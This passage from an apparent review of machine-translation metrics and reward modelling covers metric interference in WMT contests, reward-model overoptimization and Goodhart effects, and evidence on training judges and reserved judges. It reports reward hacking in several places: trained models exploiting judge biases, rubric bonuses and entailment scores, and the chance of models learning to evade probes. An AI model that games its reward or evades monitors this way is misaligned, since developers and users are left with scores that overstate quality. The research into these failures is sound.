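| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered the other three scores. Between ordinary systems, a COMET lead of more than one point usually means that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule probably overstates the preference here. Decoding with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score and lowered the COMET score.

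English to Chinese was the most extreme case. In the other three directions, decoding with COMET also raised BLEURT, but by less than it raised COMET. From English to German, for example, COMET gained 1.31 points and BLEURT gained 0.99.

Prompted or fine-tuned language models used as judges had the same problem. For Chinese to English, Pombal and colleagues also decoded with Prometheus 2, a language model built for evaluation. The Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. When they decoded with COMET instead, the Prometheus score rose only to 3.58.

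### A third of the translations

To find the source of the disagreement, Pombal and colleagues compared individual translations. They first looked at the improvement from the 7-billion-parameter Tower model to the 70-billion-parameter one, using greedy decoding for both, so no metric was involved in producing the translations. In more than 70% of cases, COMET and chrF agreed on whether the translation had improved or deteriorated.

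They then compared COMET decoding with greedy decoding on the smaller model. COMET and chrF still agreed on about 63% of the translations, but for roughly a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. The distortion in the system's average score thus came from a minority of its translations, and an evaluator who looks only at averages can't tell which ones.

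Selecting translations with BLEURT, a related metric, also raised COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting with COMET did. COMET and BLEURT have a correlation of 0.75 across translations of the same source. An evaluator who switches from COMET to BLEURT may therefore reduce the bias without removing it. Human ratings of English-to-Chinese contest entries showed a similar distortion. For the same difference in human score, a Tower system that used COMET decoding gained more on COMET than GPT-4 did.

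### What people thought of reranked translations

The drop in chrF and BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Both metrics penalize good translations whose wording differs from the reference, and Pombal and colleagues note that the two metrics may be biased against translations chosen with a neural metric.

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used a version of CometKiwi for best-of-n reranking, with up to 1,024 candidates. Four bilingual annotators scored English-to-Japanese translations from five sizes of Qwen2.5, using 50 passages per size.

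| Model size (parameters) | Average human score, 1 candidate | Average human score, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Reranking helped every model, and the 14-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates slightly outscored the largest model with one candidate. Gains in BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, had been much smaller. Across the six language pairs with plentiful training data, both scores peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. The neural metrics were more accurate in this case, although 50 passages are too few to measure the gains precisely.

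The results were different for English to Icelandic, where the Qwen models are weak and often produced garbled text mixed with words from other languages, such as Chinese. With more candidates, BLEU and chrF++ scores fell for every model except the largest, but scores on all the neural metrics kept rising. Tan and colleagues had used different metrics for selection and evaluation to avoid metric interference, but this didn't expose the failure because the neural metrics used for evaluation also didn't detect the mixing of languages.

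### The 2024 translation contest

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest that first publishes an automatic ranking and later replaces it with a human one. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 11 language pairs. Unbabel-Tower70B, which used MBR decoding with COMET, came first in the automatic ranking for every pair but did less well in the human ranking.

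| Language pair | Automatic place | Human rank | In the top group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 1 | 1–2 | Yes |
| English–Czech | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| English–Hindi | 1 | 1–4 | Yes |
| English–Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | No |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 1 | 3–4 | Yes |
| English–Russian | 1 | 3–5 | Yes |
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 4 | No |
| English–German | 1 | 2–9 | Yes |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1 | 4–8 | Yes |
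| English–Spanish | 1 | 5–9 | No |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 7 | Yes |

A range such as 5–9 covers the places that the statistical tests cannot rule out, and human reference translations are ranked too. The organizers count a system as winning a language pair if it is in the top group of machine systems. By this definition, Tower won eight pairs, more than any other participant's system. But the groups can be large, and Tower's seventh place in English–Japanese counts as a win. English–Czech was the only pair in which Tower had a higher average human score than every other machine system.

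Tower was therefore a strong system, but its automatic results made it look unbeatable. Kocmi and colleagues think this is probably because their ranking used COMET, the same metric Tower used in decoding. The overlap was less direct than that. According to *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024), the automatic ranking averaged CometKiwi-DA-XL and MetricX-23-XL, which the organizers chose for their different architectures and pretrained models. CometKiwi belongs to the COMET family but uses no reference, and MetricX is a Google metric. If interference explains Tower's clean sweep, decoding with COMET must also have raised its scores on related metrics.

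### Five metrics in 2025

The organizers of the 2025 contest broadened the automatic ranking, which for most language pairs averaged five scores, three from trained metrics (CometKiwi-XL, XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24) and two from language models prompted to act as judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in this ranking in all but one language pair. In the human evaluation, it performed considerably worse than the top-rated systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, winning 14 language pairs.

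*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for English to Egyptian Arabic that show how a broader average can still put the wrong system first. Higher is better in every column except the automatic place.

| System | Automatic place | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | Command A | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
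| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

Both language models scored Gemini higher, but all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher. With all the scores weighted equally, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked above Gemini. The scores split the same way for English–Czech, although Gemini came second there.

The preliminary report had warned that some participants had optimized their systems for the metrics in the ranking, and that averaging several metrics was only a partial remedy because the trained ones tend to agree with one another. Some had used GEMBA-ESA, one of the prompted judges' methods, as a reward. Shy-hunyuan-MT's results fit this warning, but a gap between automatic and human rankings doesn't by itself show how a system was built.

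The automatic ranking also affects which systems people evaluate. In 2025, the organizers chose the eight highest-ranked systems that met their limits on size and openness, then added the highest-ranked of the rest until they had about 18 per language pair. Systems outside this selection kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system with inflated scores can therefore displace a better one from the human evaluation without anyone discovering the mistake.

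### Correcting the score

Pombal and colleagues used the 2024 contest to test a correction, MintAdjust, which estimates the COMET scores that translations would normally receive given their scores on other metrics. It needs no human ratings:

1. Collect translations from a system that didn't use COMET to choose its outputs, such as Tower with greedy decoding.
2. Train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
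3. Replace the actual COMET scores of the contest systems with the predicted ones.

Suppose a translation chosen with COMET gets a COMET score of 90, but translations with similar scores on the other four metrics usually get 87. The corrected score will be close to 87.

To test the result, Pombal and colleagues compared Tower with every other system in the contest and measured how well each metric's preferences matched the human raters'. The agreement for each pair of systems is 1 − |p_h − p_m|, where p_h is the p-value for people preferring one system and p_m is the p-value for the metric preferring the same system. The table shows the averages over 11 language pairs. The strong rivals are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

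| Score | Tower against all rivals | Tower against strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET, corrected by MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction made no difference overall and helped only slightly against strong rivals. Results were similar on individual translations, where accuracy against strong rivals rose from 44.6% to 45.5%. One reason may be that the other metrics are also somewhat distorted, so the predictions inherit part of the bias.

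More surprisingly, COMET, the metric Tower had used for decoding, agreed with human judgments at least as well as xCOMET or MetricX did, so switching to either of those would not have improved the ranking. ChrF is less closely related to the COMET family, but it is much less accurate.

Other versions of MintAdjust did better. One that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other contest systems reached 0.866 against all rivals. But it was the best of 18 versions tested on the same data, so its lead is probably partly luck. Averaging the same metrics, after rescaling their scores for individual translations, reached 0.846 without any prediction. Even a perfect correction would only give the score COMET normally assigns to such translations, not the share of them that contain errors.

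### Searching with an entailment score

The contest organizers had human ratings to correct their automatic ranking. *Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system that uses the same entailment model to choose answers and to score their faithfulness. One part of the system selects retrieved passages that are relevant but not repetitive. The other uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible answers and follow-up retrievals, spending more effort on branches that have earned high rewards.

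The reward comes from RoBERTa-large-mnli, a widely used entailment model. It compares each sentence of an answer with the retrieved evidence and computes

P(entailment) − 0.2·P(neutral) − 2·P(contradiction).

Each sentence's score is the one it gets with the most favorable piece of evidence, and the answer's reward is the average of its sentence scores. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is never trained on this reward.

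Xu and colleagues used RoBERTa-large-mnli again to measure faithfulness. Attribution precision is the share of claims that the cited evidence supports, and the contradiction rate is the share that it contradicts. Exact match compares the answer with a reference answer and doesn't involve the entailment model. The figures are averages over six sets of questions.

| System | Exact match | Attribution precision | Contradiction rate |
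|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval and generation | 25.8 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| With passage selection only | 34.5 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| With search only | 31.2 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| With both | 37.1 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

The search raised exact match by 5.4 points, so it did improve the answers. Passage selection raised exact match by 8.7 points but attribution precision by only 0.06, compared with 0.30 for the search. Some of this difference is probably real, because better passages don't stop a model from adding unsupported claims. But the search picks answers that RoBERTa-large-mnli scores highly, so attribution precision would rise even if the search found only answers that the model scores highly by mistake.

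More search raised attribution precision further, from 0.68 with 8 simulated search paths to 0.85 with 24 and 0.87 with 64. F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, also rose, from 40.5 to 45.8 and then 46.1, so the improvement wasn't confined to the entailment score. Neither exact match nor F1 measures how many of the answers' claims lack support in the passages, because a correct short answer can rest on invented evidence.

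Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the entailment model may miss subtle contradictions in specialized fields such as law and medicine, which both the search and the evaluation would then fail to detect.

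## What determines how fast a training judge loses validity

Roit and colleagues' judge caught a much smaller share of failures after training, while ReForm's judge still agreed closely with human annotators. This difference is partly due to how much training changed each model. It also depends on the judge's errors, especially those the model can learn to trigger.

### The rise and fall of the true score

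The best-known measurements come from experiments that Gao and colleagues ran in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for so many tests, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its choices. When a smaller model's score was used for optimization, that score kept rising throughout, while the larger model's score rose and then fell.

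They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The change in the large model's score fitted two formulas:

best-of-n reranking: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, not the penalty strengths used earlier. α describes the initial benefit of optimization, and β describes how quickly that benefit turns into damage. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

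The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates. The whole gain would be lost at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million candidates, so ordinary reranking would never reach that point. Reinforcement learning can, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced.

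Larger reward models had a lower β, so the true score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the two scores.

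A KL penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. It didn't raise the true score that a model reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later experiments by Rafailov and colleagues in which direct preference optimization, which has no reward model in the training loop, produced the same rise and fall. A team that uses a judge only to label preference pairs therefore can't assume that more training is safe.

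### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Developers use a KL penalty to keep the model close to outputs on which the judge is still accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

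Suppose the probability that an output scores above t is 1/t², so one output in 100 million scores above 10,000. A model that learns to write such an output once per 1,000 responses raises its average score by at least 10. The other 999 responses are unchanged, so the divergence is only about 0.01 nats. If the high scores are pure error, users gain nothing. With a high enough t, the average score can rise by any amount while the divergence stays arbitrarily small. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, a divergence of 0.01 nats could raise the average by less than 0.15.

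Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The two open reward models they examined seemed to have light tails. They searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. Putting the best text they found into 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the score by about 0.02 points.

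Most faithfulness scores lie between 0 and 1, and this catastrophic case can't occur with a bounded reward. Smaller distortions still can, such as the increase in refusals under a KL penalty in the copying study. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

Penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence may work better. A note on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into the paper, mentions a 2025 proof by Laidlaw and colleagues. They showed that the training reward can't exceed the true reward by more than a certain amount if the two correlate well enough at the start and the chi-squared divergence stays small. This divergence is the average ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, minus 1, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the example above, the KL divergence is 0.01 but the chi-squared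 divergence is about 100, so penalizing chi-squared divergence would prevent the trick.

### Errors a model can learn to produce

Benchmark accuracy poorly predicts how a judge's errors affect training. Gupta and Joshi's distinction between random and systematic errors is more useful.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. If the judge has detection rate d and specificity s, they shrink the training signal by a factor of

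J = d + s − 1.

With a detection rate of 80% and a specificity of 95%, J is 0.75, so the model learns at about three quarters of the normal speed. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information, and below zero they reinforce failure. The formula has exceptions. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false pass exploitable if the model can produce the triggering pattern often enough for training to reinforce it. One such pattern can ruin even a judge with a low error rate. In the experiments with a flawed arithmetic checker, Egashira and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) found that systematic errors could delay training, stall it or make it collapse. The loss of accuracy followed the product of how often the starting model produced the pattern and how much extra reward the pattern earned.

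Systematic errors that a model can't exploit do much less harm. In an experiment by Zhang that Gupta and Joshi review, flawed tests of computer programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points. But the false passes didn't become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how long a model takes to find a judge's weakness. They added a bonus to a judge's score whenever a response had a particular feature, and kept the score without the bonus as a reference. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight combinations of feature and dataset. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of them, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and never did in the other two.

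The model found a feature sooner if the feature already tended to accompany good answers. It took 68 and 116 steps to find the two features most associated with good answers early in training, and 460 and 478 steps to find the two least associated. How fast a feature then spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. The model produced the slowest-spreading feature in only 66% of attempts when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the others. There were only six runs, but the pattern would help explain why models trained on a faithfulness score learn so readily to copy.

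### False passes measured during training

Few experiments measure a training judge's false passes directly. Wang (2026) did so in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using school mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and no KL penalty. The judge saw each problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer, and Wang set its cutoff so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training.

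The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of new problems before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Judge | AUC before training | Detection rate before training | Detection rate, steps 101–150 | New problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 84% | 53% | 33% |
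| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 74% | 14% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 72% | 24% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 73% | 11% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 55% | 9% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 57% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 55% | 1% | 9% |

Every judge became much worse at catching wrong solutions. The strongest judge took about 49 training steps to lose 30% of its initial detection rate, while the others took between 13 and 23. The wrong solutions that passed were mostly fluent, with a mistaken setup or an arithmetic error. In one, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

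Gao and colleagues saw the true score rise before it fell, but in these runs accuracy on new problems never rose noticeably. The judge was not always the cause, because the half-billion-parameter model still showed no clear gain when Wang rewarded correct answers directly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 5 points with that reward.

Wang's results suggest that how soon a judge fails depends more on its own accuracy than on how capable the trained model is relative to it. Some researchers expect a judge to fail sooner when the model is relatively more capable. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger advantage over the half-billion-parameter model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter one, yet it lost half of its initial detection rate 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations of judge and model are too few to separate the two explanations statistically,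 and the judge was smaller than the model in only one of them. A judge's size isn't a reliable guide either, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with detection rates of 53%, 24% and 11%.

### A weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) followed longer training runs on open-ended questions about medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". The judge decided whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

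They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and a small KL penalty. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the responses but did not influence training.

To find out what the model was learning, they looked at criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

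exploitation rate = Σ w·N·P / Σ w·N.

For each criterion, w is its weight, N is 1 if the judge newly credits it, and P is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. If the judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 39 of those credits, the rate is 39%.

| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
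| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's score rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then leveled off. By the end, the panel considered most of the additional credit the model received to be wrong. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close throughout.

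The rise in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level. The rate omits any mistake that even one panel member shares, so it may be too low. But a criterion whose verdict keeps changing counts as new each time the judge credits it, so a judge that makes mistakes would have a rate above zero even if the model learned nothing. The panel also makes mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and scientific experts, the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the strong judge's 15–28% rate may be the panel's errors.

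The result held at other model sizes. With the weak judge on medical questions, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the trained model makes little difference.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response implied or omitted, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. These shares hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits. Training mostly led the model to make more of the errors that the judge had missed from the start.

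A stronger judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After a model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred its response to the original model's for 86% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original model's response for 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should include, so training did little to discourage other faults. As with the faithful but unhelpful ferry replies, the score was often accurate but left out qualities that matter.

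### Knowing when to stop

The weak judge's score never indicated when to stop training. In every run, it peaked at the last checkpoint or one evaluation earlier, even after the panel's score had begun to fall. The model trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Its score there peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gains.

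Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the model's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they show the model the rubric and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how likely the same model would be to write those responses without seeing the rubric:

gap = average of [ log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt, rubric) ],

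where y is a response written with the rubric in view, and the average is per token. The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the model learns to write, without the rubric, what it would write if it could see the criteria. If training instead favors text that only satisfies the judge, those responses become less likely without the rubric and the gap widens again.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of it. For the three model sizes trained with the weak medical judge, stopping training at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the judge's own score peaked. These losses are small, but HealthBench suggests that the panel's score understated the harm.

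The gap requires no second judge, but it can only help choose a checkpoint, not estimate how many outputs fail. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not test the gap with a faithfulness reward.

### Probes on a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a judge can stay valid during training. It uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to reduce factual errors in long answers by Gemma-3-12B. Monitoring probes flag claims that are probably false. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and reward probes score its retractions and corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes.

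If a model's training reward comes from a probe on its own activations, the model might learn to hide whatever the probe detects. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so training could change the text but not how the frozen copy processed it.

After 360 training steps, the team used the reward probes to pick the best of 32 attempts to fix each error. The selected attempts succeeded about equally often whether the probes ran on the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's. The probes could therefore still rank attempts using the trained model's activations, although the team had expected that they might not. Success rates had also risen during training, and the model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. The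 full system made 58% fewer factual errors than the original model, mostly because it inserted corrections as it wrote. The trained model alone made 10% fewer.

However, a probe can miss many errors despite a good ranking. The monitoring probes, whose scores were never used to train the model, detected 56% of errors in the trained model's outputs when the system inserted corrections into the answer and 61% when it didn't. Some of the misses came from another probe, which first had to find the right words to check, so these figures don't show that training lowered the detection rate.

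Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the final results, with the same prompts and tools it used to produce the probes' labels. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of correction, the probes will learn to reward that kind and the final evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this. They also say that further training might teach a model to evade the probes. A frozen copy prevents the model from changing the activations that the probes read, but the text can still mislead it, as it could the frozen entailment models in earlier sections.

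### Retraining the judge

When a judge loses validity because the model has changed, an obvious remedy is to retrain the judge on the model's new outputs. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. Suppose a team covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same in every round, the final true score is

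d(α − β log d + β log k).

This is βd log k more than a single round would give. Four rounds add about 1.4βd and eight add about 2.1βd, so each doubling adds the same amount. The α term doesn't change, so retraining reduces the damage from moving into unfamiliar text but not the ordinary winner's curse.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea in simulations, again with a large reward model as the reference. The gap between training score and true score shrank from round to round, but it never closed. The improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original model in each round was the most reliable approach.

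*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this to faithfulness. It trained two copies of the same base model, one to detect unfaithful answers and the other to generate them. In each round, the detector checks each of the generator's answers ten times. The generator earns more reward the more often the detector fails to flag the answer, but none if it fails all ten times. The detector then trains on the generator's new answers, mixed with faithful ones.

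On RAGTruth, a collection of human-labeled outputs, three rounds raised the detector's average detection rate from 63.1% to 72.4%, while the share of its flags that were correct fell from 79.6% to 77.2%. The changing generator was essential. In a separate test on LLM-AggreFact, two rounds with a changing generator raised the detector's score from 82.5 to 84.4. With a fixed generator, the score rose to 83.3 in the first round and then dropped to 73.6 in the second.

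The process also needed information neither model could supply. An answer earned reward only if it lacked the correct answer from an existing question set or named something that appeared in neither the question nor the documents. When Yang and colleagues removed these checks, the generator earned a perfect reward by writing faithful answers, which the detector didn't flag. None of the ten answers they inspected was unfaithful, compared with nine of ten with the checks. Without the checks, the detector would have learned from faithful answers labeled as unfaithful.

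Retraining also covers only weaknesses that someone has already found. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues retrained a judge on patterns that had fooled it. The average number of false passes in a training run fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found other patterns that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

A retrained judge becomes a training judge again once it supplies the next round's rewards. Yang and colleagues measured their detector on outputs from systems never trained to satisfy it. If a developer used the detector as a reward, its 72.4% detection rate would apply only at the start of training.

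## How far a second judge is independent of the first

A developer who can't trust the training judge's score usually measures the result with a second judge that wasn't used to supply the reward or select outputs. This breaks the direct link between the score and the training target. But the second judge gives a reliable failure rate only if it doesn't miss the same failures as the training judge.

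### What the remedy assumes

The remedy assumes conditional independence. Among unfaithful outputs, the chance that the reserved judge misses one must not depend on whether the training judge missed it:

P(reserved judge misses | training judge misses) = P(reserved judge misses).

In the earlier filter example, 875 summaries passed the training judge, and 20 of them were unfaithful. Suppose a reserved judge with the same detection rate (80%) and specificity (95%) checks those 875. If its misses are independent of the training judge's, it misses 20% of the unfaithful summaries and catches 16. If the two judges' misses overlap so much that it misses 70% of them, it catches only 6.

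Testing each judge separately can't distinguish these cases, because in both the reserved judge would catch 80 of the 100 failures in the unfiltered summaries. With strong overlap, it would miss 14 of the 20 failures that the training judge missed and only 6 of the other 80.

If the judges' false alarms are independent, the reserved judge also wrongly flags about 43 of the 855 faithful summaries. It then reports a failure rate m of 6.7% with independent misses and 5.6% with overlapping ones. A careful team would correct for the judge's known detection rate d and specificity s:

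estimated failure rate = [ m − (1 − s) ] / (d + s − 1).

This gives the true rate of 2.3% if the two judges' misses are independent, but only 0.8% if they overlap. The lower figure is about a third of the true rate, though still closer to it than the training judge's figure of zero.

Training can also change how common each kind of failure is. In an earlier example, three models with very different true failure rates all had a rate of 1% when measured with the training judge. The table adds the rates that would be measured with a reserved judge, ignoring false alarms.

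| After training | True failure rate | Training judge | Reserved judge, independent misses | Reserved judge, overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught and missed failures shrink equally | 1.25% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Missed failures stay as common | 3% | 1% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Missed failures spread | 10% | 1% | 8% | 3.6% |

Overlap does no harm in the top row, because the mix of failures hasn't changed. It matters when most of the remaining failures are ones the training judge misses, and training on that judge tends to produce that mix. In the bottom row, the reserved judge reveals a problem, but even after correction for its 80% detection rate, its estimate is 4.5% instead of the correct 10%.

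### Judges that differ only in their seeds

The reranking experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled test of this assumption. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text the model sees. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, again with different seeds, to produce the 25 judges per size mentioned earlier. On ordinary test data for one task, deciding whether an article entails its summary, the largest judges averaged 91.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point.

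The judge used for reranking scored its own choices highest. Judges with the same pretraining scored them lower, and judges with different pretraining scored them lower still. Larger judges showed the same gap. When two judges with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 candidates for summary quality or for helpfulness in dialogue, they disagreed more than half the time.

A judge fine-tuned again from the same base model is therefore a poor reserved judge, even if its errors on a benchmark look unremarkable. Separate training labels don't solve this. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one for training and the other for measurement. The two scores diverged as the language model moved away from its starting point. Because both reward models came from base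 models with the same pretraining data, the gap between them may understate how far the training score had drifted from the truth.

### Why combining judges helps only partly

If judges make different mistakes, a developer can also combine several into an ensemble and train on the combined score. An output that one judge scores too highly then gains less from that mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five judges in several ways, including the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement.

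The ensembles worked better than single judges, especially when their members had different pretraining. In one reranking test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger T5 judge compared the selected summaries with the starting model's. It rated the selected summary better 85.3% of the time when a single judge had made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining had, and 90% when an ensemble with different pretraining had.

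That larger T5 judge was trained on the same labels as the judges it was checking, so its errors might resemble theirs. The researchers therefore also prompted PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on those labels, to judge the outputs. Its judgments also favored ensembles. But after reinforcement learning, they showed further optimization making the outputs worse in cases the T5 judge had missed.

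Ensembles of judges failed when all their members favored the same feature. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about half, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the outputs far from the judges' training data, where all the judges extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their scores then agree closely, so penalizing disagreement doesn't help.

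Ensembles offered little improvement with an entailment reward. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether the reward came from any single judge or from the ensemble. The judges may all have been correct to rate these summaries as faithful, so adding more faithfulness judges wouldn't reveal the lost information.

### When the reference judge is misled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a stronger judge is a safer check than another judge of the same kind, using general instructions rather than faithfulness. Their "gold-standard" judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which had worked well as a training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. Some of these predicted the score directly. Others,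 called reasoning judges, learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and wrote out their own reasoning before giving a score.

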